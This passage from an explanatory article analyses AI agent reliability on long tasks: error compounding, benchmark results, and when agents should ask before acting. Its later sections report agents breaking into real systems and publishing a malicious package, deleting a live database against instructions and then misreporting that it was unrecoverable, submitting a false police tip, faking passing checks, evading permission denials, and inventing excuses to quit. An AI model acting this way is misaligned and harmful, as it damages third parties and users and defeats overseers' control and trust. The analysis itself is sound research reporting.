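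Reliability also improved unevenly. It rose moderately on τ-bench, where agents choose from a limited set of actions, and barely on GAIA, where they can search the open web. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable on GAIA. Those two and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models in the tracker, and all three are older than GPT-6 Astra.

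According to the paper, reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy unless accuracy is nearly perfect. Under its consistency formula, an agent that averages 80% success could have an outcome score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so its average is a poor guide to its consistency. The score cannot fall below 0.81 at 95% accuracy, or below 0.96 at 99%.

The study's main weakness is that it used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The team's audit also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA tasks. The team's software had left the answer key in a folder the agents could open, and in many cases an agent browsed to a website that hosted a copy. The audit also found that every task involving an Excel file had been failing because a software component was missing. The team fixed these problems for the final version, but they show how easily a harness can make a model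 look better or worse than it is.

### Twenty edits to one document

When an agent runs the same task five times, it starts fresh each time, but in much office work each job builds on the result of the last. A spreadsheet may pass through an agent every week for a year, and an error made in March will still be there in June unless somebody corrects it.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a test of such work called DELEGATE-52. It covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, sheet music and descriptions of crystals. Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version for comparison, and writing thousands of those would be very expensive. The researchers avoided this by using edits that can be reversed:

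1. A model receives a real document and an instruction to change it. For example, it must split the accounts of Hack Club, a nonprofit, into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives its own result and the opposite instruction, which is to merge the files into one ledger in date order. The two edits form a round trip that should restore the original.
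3. A program written for that type of document, called a parser, extracts the content of the original and the restored version, and a second program compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score.
4. The restored document, with any errors, goes into the next round trip with a different edit.

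The reconstruction score measures how similar the model's version of a document is to the original after ten round trips, or 20 interactions. A perfect model would score 100%. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also gave the model related documents that it did not need.

Under this method, a model could get full marks by ignoring both instructions and returning the original document. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 individual edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of the edits, and only part of it in 17%. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

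All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, the best three were Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a similarity score of 81%, Claude Opus 4.6, with 73%, and GPT 5.4, with 72%. Their scores fell by about 25% on average, compared with about 50% across all the models. A lower score does not necessarily mean that content disappeared. For the two Claude models, about three quarters of the damage was content that was still present but wrong, which is harder to notice than a missing section.

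Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98% on Python programs, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Python was the only kind of document on which most models reached that level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on only 11 of the 52 kinds. The models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

In this main experiment, the model received the documents as text and wrote out the changed versions in a single reply, rather than working as an agent. The researchers also put four GPT models in a basic harness that let them read and write files and run Python code. Their scores fell by an average of six percentage points. GPT 5.4 fell only from 71.5% to 68.3% and used code for 45% of its edits, while GPT 4.1 fell by nine points and used code for 10%.

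### Do the losses compound?

Laban and colleagues describe these errors as compounding over long interactions. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of a document's content after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. That is a smaller loss than under strict compounding, where a document would lose the same fraction of its remaining content on every trip and have 56% (0.943^10) left after ten.

| Model | Kept after 1 round trip | Expected after 10 | Actually kept after 10 |
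|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

The damage accumulated, but more slowly as the work went on. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content on its first round trip and less than 1% of what remained on its tenth. The slowdown also varied between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but about 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have missed that gap.

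One reason for the slowdown is that each document had only five to ten possible edits, so most were repeated within ten trips. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 repeated a single edit for all ten trips and kept 87.1%, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the edits varied. New kinds of edit evidently cause most of the damage. Agents could therefore do worse than in the main results on office work that keeps bringing new requests, and better on a routine monthly update.

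The losses had begun to shrink before any edit was repeated, so repetition cannot be the only reason they shrank. On the fifth trip, GPT 5.4 lost 3.2% of what remained, a little over half its initial rate.

Differences between documents probably explain some of the rest, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard rate. If half the documents were never damaged and the other half lost 11.4% of their remaining content on every trip, the average after one trip would be 94.3%, the same as for GPT 5.4. After ten trips it would be 65%, rather than the 56% expected if every document lost 5.7% per trip, even though neither group's rate of loss had changed. Something similar may happen within a document if the passages that are hardest for a model to reproduce are damaged first.

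The averages also don't show how suddenly the damage happens. Most of it came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points. These large losses accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, and 45% of its runs had none. Because the researchers scored every round trip, their data directly show the hazard rate, which is the chance that a run with no large loss so far will have one on the next trip. METR's pass-or-fail results cannot show this directly. For GPT 5.4, the rate was 14% on the first trip and averaged about 4% per trip over the last four.

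The documents kept degrading even after the losses slowed. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, again with repeated edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59% at the end, and was still falling. Longer documents also lost more of their content. In a smaller test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of a document of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60% of one ten times as long.

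### How much does the test say about real work?

In a Hacker News discussion, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison criticized the result for the basic harness. He argued that regular users already know not to pass long texts through a model repeatedly. He thought the harness mostly did the same thing with an extra step, because the model read a file and then wrote it out again.

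Willison also wondered whether the researchers' instructions had encouraged models to edit files with Python, which would have let them change one line without rewriting the rest. The instructions let the models choose, and even GPT 5.4 rewrote files directly in about half of its edits. A harness that steered models towards small, targeted changes might well do better. It would help less with edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, which were among the hardest in the test.

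Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, later published a clarification titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. The test measures how well content survives, not whether a model completed the user's task or satisfied the user. Microsoft also says the test's simple harness does not represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with repeated checks and tools built for particular file types. The clarification gives no figures for how much these measures help.

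The clarification of what the score measures is fair. Users rarely ask for an edit and then its exact reverse, and a score for the pair cannot show which one went wrong. But if the document differs from the original after both edits, at least one of them caused the change, and a user who asked only for expenses to be sorted by category would not want the amounts to change.

Models newer than those in the test would probably lose less of the content, because models have improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 15% of the content over 20 interactions, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept 72%.

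### Commercial agents and office files

A more recent paper, *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), evaluated the finished files that three commercial agents produced when given 170 editing tasks. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Doubao and WorkBuddy, and the tasks involved spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. The results date from September 2026. In one task, the agent must correct California's electricity total for January from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The new figure must appear in the workbook, in the chart on a slide and in any conclusions that depend on it. Other states, other months and the original records must not change.

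An agent passed a task only if it made every required change and left everything protected alone.

| Difficulty | Codex | WorkBuddy | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50 tasks) | 84% | 86% | 58% |
| Medium (70 tasks) | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| Hard (50 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 92% to 100% of attempts at the hard tasks, the agents delivered a full set of files that would open, so a user who checked only that the files had arrived would have seen few problems. Codex made every requested change in the easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. WorkBuddy's operators reported a more troublesome case, in which the agent replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number. The number was correct at the time but would not update when the data changed.

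Codex met a little under half of the content requirements in the hard tasks, weighted by importance, so the zeros in the bottom row don't mean that the work was useless. Wu and Wu used strict automatic checks that may reject some acceptable alternatives, and no human judged the files. The results also don't show which product is best, because the agents did not work under matched conditions and the researchers scored selected outputs instead of always taking the first attempt. The 50 hard tasks were variations on only four sets of business records, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

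### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a client would accept the work. It gives agents real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% when set to high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

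That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, measured on whole projects rather than isolated edits. But the success rate is an average, like the 80% of the two imaginary agents. A client who gave Fable 5.2 ten such projects could expect about four to match a professional's work, and would still have to find out which ones did.

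## Why does one mistake lead to more?

An agent builds on its own earlier work, so a mistake at one step can cause mistakes in later ones. Suppose the expenses agent reads a hotel bill of 180 euros as 180 dollars. The wrong amount goes into the spreadsheet, and every total that includes it is wrong too. The agent may also conclude that the hotel charges in dollars and misread its next bill. And the mistake stays in the agent's context, where it can make the model more likely to err on unrelated receipts.

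Many mistakes don't spread. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding the step responsible for a failed run, notes that failed runs often contain several errors. The agent repairs some of them, others do no harm, and only some contribute to the failure.

### Damaged files and false beliefs

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent analysing a database. Early on, the agent builds a table that mistakenly includes deleted records, then uses it in all its later analyses. The results are too high, even if the later queries are otherwise correct.

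*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, measured how common this is. In a "cascade error", the agent does the right thing in a turn but uses wrong results from an earlier one. These were the most common of three kinds of error tied to long sessions, ahead of forgetting relevant information and working from the wrong version of the analysis. Together the three kinds accounted for 52% of failures for GPT-5.4, and for as many as 69% for another model.

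Sometimes the files are fine but the agent is wrong about them. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a command fails silently and the agent issues further commands that depend on it. Rereading the files would correct a false belief like this. With a damaged spreadsheet, the agent would have to go back to the receipt, because rereading the spreadsheet would give it the same wrong amount. A false belief may also become harder to correct once the harness shortens the agent's history, since the shorter version may keep the conclusion and drop the evidence against it.

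### How a model's own errors mislead it

Sinha and colleagues tested two possible reasons why accuracy declined from turn to turn in their running-total task. Longer texts might be harder for a model to process, or the model's own wrong answers might lead it to make more. To separate these explanations, they replaced the earlier answers in the model's history with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the last total in its history, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

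Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. But accuracy fell further as the number of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models are trained largely to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

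Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

Training a model to reason before it answers made it much less prone to repeating this pattern of errors. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not have the same effect. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because it used up their context windows sooner. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that works only when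 older turns no longer matter, as in a running total.

### Does reasoning protect newer models?

Reasoning gives less protection on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it themselves. On competition maths, GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about four. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell by 10 to 20 points. Qwen3-32B is from the family that had ignored its errors in the running totals. Its accuracy on one set of problems fell from 65% to 41% after it saw one wrong solution, and to 30% after it saw two.

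Models that were shown a wrong solution did more than copy its answer. In a puzzle where players must combine four numbers to make 24, their new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were. Performance dropped on most tests even when the models were explicitly told that the solution was wrong.

The running-total histories contained only answers, whereas these solutions contained whole arguments, which models probably follow more readily. Many of the solutions also came from other models, so the experiment shows that wrong text misleads a model whether or not the model wrote it. The estimates of GPT-5's losses are imprecise because each maths contest contributed only 10 to 21 problems.

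In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong answers, presented either as the model's own earlier replies or as suggestions from the user. Performance fell by 38% in maths and 40% in coding. In tests with repeated mistakes, it fell by at least another 14% as the number of mistakes rose from one to five. The model had already failed each coding problem once, so the drop on typical problems may be smaller.

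These experiments predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and they involve sums and puzzles more than office work. To see whether self-conditioning matters in agents' tasks, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three other tests. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in an online shopping test and 48% in a test of simulated household chores looked like self-conditioning. These figures are rough because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which can happen for other reasons.

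### Tracing mistakes through 2,518 runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how mistakes spread in real runs. The study covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 in computer use (where agents typed commands into a terminal), 565 in software engineering and 102 in biological data analysis. The software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps and came from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

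A step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed itself to something, as opposed to just looking at a file.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It led the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The last condition can't mean that every mistake was fatal, since agents solved the task in 343 runs that contained one.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For software and computer use, the team also checked existing labels for all the other steps.

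AI models then sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types, grouped into ten families. They also judged whether each mistake was a new error (a root fault) or a consequence of an earlier one. Two AI judges agreed fairly well on the families (0.66) and on which mistakes were root faults (0.64), but poorly on the exact types (0.30). The table shows five of the families.

| Family of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share that were root faults |
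|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45% | 35% |
| Planning, such as a strategy that cannot work | 24% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 11% | 69% |
| Tools and environment, such as a missing program | 7% | 75% |
| Memory, such as losing earlier information | 1% | 74% |

The most common mistakes are faulty actions, and these mostly result from earlier mistakes. An agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed, for example, may issue a string of commands that the computer rejects, and each rejected command counts as a faulty action. Faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Faults of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes, so they start more failures than any other kind of mistake, though slightly less than half.

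Root faults also fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Someone who starts reading a failed run near its end will mostly find mistakes caused by earlier ones, and may have to go back a long way to find the root fault.

### What clustering does to a run

Agents were much more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. In software engineering, they got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These numbers come from the step labels alone, not from the AI judges.

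A simple model with two states shows what this does to a whole run. Suppose the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was right or wrong. Over a long run, the agent must leave the wrong state as often as it enters it. If w is the share of steps that are wrong, then for software engineering:

w × (1 − 0.404) = (1 − w) × 0.030

This gives w = 4.8%. If the first step also has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of 30 correct steps in a row is 0.97^30, or about 40%. If each step instead had an independent 4.8% chance of being wrong, the chance would be 0.952^30, or about 23%.

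When mistakes cluster, the same number of them fall in fewer runs, so more runs are clean and the rest have more mistakes each. The table compares both models with the labelled data for runs of 30 steps.

| | Independent mistakes | Two-state model | Actual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software runs with no mistake | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| Wrong steps per software run with a mistake | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
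| Computer-use runs with no mistake | 3% | 20% | 55% |
| Wrong steps per computer-use run with a mistake | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

The actual runs split even more sharply into good and bad than the two-state model predicts. Length explains some of this, since short runs are more likely to be free of mistakes and long runs have room for more of them. The runs probably also differ because some tasks suit an agent better than others.

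Such differences can make mistakes seem to cause more mistakes than they do. For example, if 90% of runs had a 2% chance of a mistake at every step, the other 10% had a 30% chance, and no mistake ever caused another, 4.8% of steps would again be wrong overall. But a step would be wrong about 20% of the time after a mistake and only 4% after a correct step, because most mistakes would happen in the error-prone runs. Some of the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% may have the same explanation. The experiments with rewritten histories are better evidence that one mistake causes another, because the researchers decided which histories contained errors.

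### Does success fall faster than independent mistakes predict?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that as tasks get longer, agents' success rate falls faster than it would if mistakes were independent. They attribute this to mistakes that lead to more mistakes.

The two-state model casts doubt on that explanation. If a single mistake ruins a task, success depends only on the chance of making the first mistake, which is 3% per step in the software figures. Further mistakes reduce the chance of success only when the agent could have recovered from the first, because they make recovery harder.

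Khanal and colleagues also argue mathematically that positively correlated errors lower the chance of an error-free run, but if the average number of errors stays the same, correlation raises that chance. As they say, correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. This means more runs with no errors as well as more runs with many.

They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks but did not measure errors at individual steps. They compared success rates across four groups of different tasks, sorted by how long each task would take a person. Tasks in the shortest group would take up to five minutes, and those in the longest at least two hours. To predict success rates if errors were independent, they assumed that medium tasks were twice as long as short ones and that long tasks were four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicted that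 it would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones. It completed 22%. In their other example, Mistral Nemo completed 12% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 29%.

Those are two of the weaker models. Applying the same formula to all ten gives a different result:

- On medium tasks, six models did worse than predicted and four did better.
- On long tasks, eight did better, including Mistral Nemo. Mistral 24B completed 63% when the formula predicted 30%.
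- Average success did not fall at all between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%).

The assumed lengths are also doubtful. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that would take a person about as long needed 15 to 25. Across all ten models, the average score, which includes credit for partial completion, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

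Khanal and colleagues also report that on very long tasks, more runs failed before completing even the first part. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% to 25%. They treat this as a sign that one error leads to others, but an agent that fails that early has had little time for this to happen. A more likely reason is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, by measuring how varied its tool calls were over five steps. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models, had the highest rate, at 19% of its runs on very long tasks. The measure may be counting exploration as a meltdown. It could also miss an agent stuck calling one tool repeatedly, since those calls would show very little variety. The researchers had not yet checked it against runs that people had labelled as meltdowns.

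Success rates could still fall faster than the formula predicts if a first mistake became more likely as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues saw signs of this in smaller models, which became less accurate over time even when their history contained no errors.

### Where agents break as tasks get longer

The finding that mistakes lead to more mistakes is consistent with the falling hazard rate in METR's data, because the two describe different sets of runs. A hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed, while the average error rate also includes runs that have already gone wrong. In the two-state model, the share of wrong steps rises from 3.0% at the first step to 4.7% at the fourth, but the chance of a first mistake stays at 3% throughout. With a mix of easy and hard tasks, that chance would fall from step to step.

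To isolate the effect of length, researchers need to compare shorter and longer versions of the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues did this with tasks in four domains (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots), testing GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in each. They lengthened tasks either by adding steps the agent could not skip, such as checking a file's permissions, or by joining several tasks into one. They defined length as the number of actions an ideal agent would need, so that an agent's retries did not count.

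As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after only a few extensions, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. Success on robot tasks fell steeply even when the researchers lengthened them only slightly.

The plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that each added part became riskier as the task grew. If the risk were constant, with a 90% chance of completing each part, the agent's success would fall from 90% to 81%, 73% and 66%, with the largest loss at the beginning. The hazard rate can therefore rise as one kind of task gets longer, even though it falls across METR's varied collection of tasks.

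Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to bad planning, limited memory and instructions that the agent stopped following. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments data, and the agent later proposes doing so in a clean-up step. An AI judge assigned the causes. It agreed well with a human expert, but the comparison covered only 40 runs. The exact breaking points are probably out of date, since both models are from 2025 and newer ones can handle longer tasks.

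### Failures that leave no sign

Rahman and colleagues report that the last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs (a caption in the same paper gives 83.5%). They call these failures silent.

About half of these silent endings, in which a failed run ends on a step labelled correct, result from how the researchers labelled the runs. The annotators found no wrong step in about 43% of all failed runs, so the last step in those runs was necessarily labelled correct. Among failed runs that did contain a mistake, roughly seven in ten ended on a step labelled correct. This label means only that the step made sense given what the agent knew, so it could apply to a step where the agent admitted that it had failed.

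Annotators found no wrong step in 588 runs, which also limits how much a first mistake can explain. Rahman and colleagues think that failure built up gradually in these runs through several weak decisions, but some may contain mistakes that the annotators missed. Among runs with a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5%, never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%, and carried on without correcting it in 72.6%. All three happened in only 13.7% of these runs.

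An agent can also complete its task and still do damage. Rahman and colleagues used a keyword search to find possible unsafe actions across all the runs, and an AI judge to assess them. The main judge identified 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. It rated all of them unnecessary and 75% irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One run counted as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, had cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

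Irreversible, destructive actions were rare, occurring in 3 to 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs (about 1% at most), depending on the judge. Some agents also faked success, for example by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check.

Fifty-four percent of the unsafe actions were at steps that the annotators had labelled correct. The labels recorded whether a step led the agent away from solving its task, and an action such as deleting someone's files to free up disk space can be unsafe without doing that.

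## When do agents press on where they should have stopped or asked?

Some harmful failures happen when an agent has the skill for a task but acts on a doubtful decision without checking with anyone. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, one agent freed up disk space by deleting a folder that held the only copy of an experiment. It was able to delete the folder correctly, but it should have asked first. At every step an agent can go ahead, ask the user or stop, and the best choice depends on the downsides of each.

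### The cost of asking and the cost of acting

A question takes up the user's attention and holds up the work. Acting without asking risks harm. Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and A the cost of asking. If the user's answer would always prevent the error, the agent should ask whenever:

q × H > A

Suppose the manager's company now lets the expenses agent pay claims as well as prepare them. The agent is right 95% of the time at everything it does, and each question it asks takes €2 worth of the manager's time.

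| | Filling in a cell | Making a payment that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | €10 | €3,000 |
| Expected harm of acting without asking | €0.50 | €150 |
| Cost of asking | €2 | €2 |
| Better choice | Fill it in | Ask |
| Accuracy above which asking isn't worthwhile | 80% | 99.93% |

The agent is equally accurate at filling in the spreadsheet and making the payment, but it should ask only about the payment. A wrong cell does little harm because somebody can still correct it before the claim goes out. If nobody would ever look at the spreadsheet again, a wrong cell could do as much harm as a wrong payment.

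The formula holds only if the manager reads the question properly. If the manager catches only a fraction c of the errors, asking is worthwhile when c × q × H is greater than A. Too many questions can lower c, because users may stop reading them. An agent that checked the date, amount, currency and payer on all 14 receipts would ask 56 questions. Answering them would take €112 worth of the manager's time to prevent €28 of expected harm, and the manager might then approve the payment without reading it. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it asks well.

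The agent also has to estimate q, and the Princeton team found that agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that was wrongly certain about every payment would never ask about one. It is usually easier to judge how bad an error would be than how likely it is, which is a good reason to require the agent to ask before every large payment, however confident it is.

Stopping makes sense when nobody is available to answer the agent's question, or when the agent could finish only in ways the user would not allow. The user loses the value of the unfinished work, but the agent can often reduce that loss, for instance by leaving a payment as a draft.

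### Discounting the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

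In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting the model partway through the run and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. Something in the run's long history had evidently skewed how the model interpreted the evidence,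 which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

By the formula above, even a 5% chance of attacking a real company should have been enough to make Mythos 5 stop, because the harm would be large and the only benefit was finishing a test. When it saw signs of the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the target was real, without addressing whom that step might hurt.

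An internal research model spent time checking whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet, and broke into third-party accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, since it carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns from points in the same run.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of such situations to compare models. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on a real network.

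Models did not always stop when they were blocked. Anthropic estimated that the automatic permission check in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a small number of reruns, the model often tried something similar after a denial. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another incident, generally gave up its attack once blocked.

### Deleted data

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name and could be reached from the test network. The model almost never questioned this assumption, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

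In a better-known case from ordinary use, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with the platform in July 2025. Lemkin said he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

Nobody had told Opus 4.7 which systems it was allowed to attack, so a clearer instruction might have prevented the first deletion. Replit's agent, however, already had an instruction from Lemkin that answered the question it should have asked. The second deletion would not have happened if the agent had followed that instruction or had been unable to delete the database.

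### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a form for tips about the killing. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

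The instructions forbade the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. They did not rule out submitting forms, because whoever wrote them had listed several irreversible actions without thinking of this one.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to anyone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised the delay, though they had no way of noticing the error themselves, and even a detective who received the tip would have seen nothing unusual about it.

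In this case, the people harmed would have been investigators and a grieving family, none of whom had delegated anything to the agent. An agent that considers only the consequences for its user will ask too rarely when its mistakes affect other people.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases from its tests and its staff's own use of Claude. Models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of their tools. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company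 says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

Persistence also makes agents useful. If an agent finds a spreadsheet locked and looks for another copy in the same folder, most managers would be pleased. Guessing the finance director's password is also a way around an obstacle, but the agent has to recognise that somebody put that obstacle there on purpose.

### Training an agent to ask less

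Developers have a commercial reason to discourage questions, and this can influence how they train models. Anthropic reports training two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's training left these exercises out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

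There was weak evidence that the exercises made the first version of the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released the second version. It now considers removing the exercises a mistake, and no longer believes that they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

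A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such exercises. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The median score was 6 at the midpoint, 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for the further-trained copy. The experiment doesn't show what the penalty for questions did, because Anthropic had changed the penalty and the exercises together.

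The employees' preference is still evidence that too much asking burdens users, although it doesn't show how many of the first version's questions were unnecessary. People notice interruptions, but they rarely learn which questions prevented a serious mistake. A developer that trains mainly on users' satisfaction could therefore end up with an agent that asks too little.

Agents can also stop too soon. Anthropic found that in roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes, Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and then reasoned its way around it. In about a fifth of these, the model made up an excuse to give up, for example by reconsidering whether a task was possible and then declaring it impossible. In the largest group, about two fifths, it reasoned that the tests would not check whether it followed the rule. Rewarding a model whenever it stops would presumably encourage excuses for giving up, so the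 training has to include similar tasks where carrying on is correct.

### Why teams of agents check less

When several agents share a task, each can leave it to another to raise a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The basic team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who could not message each other.

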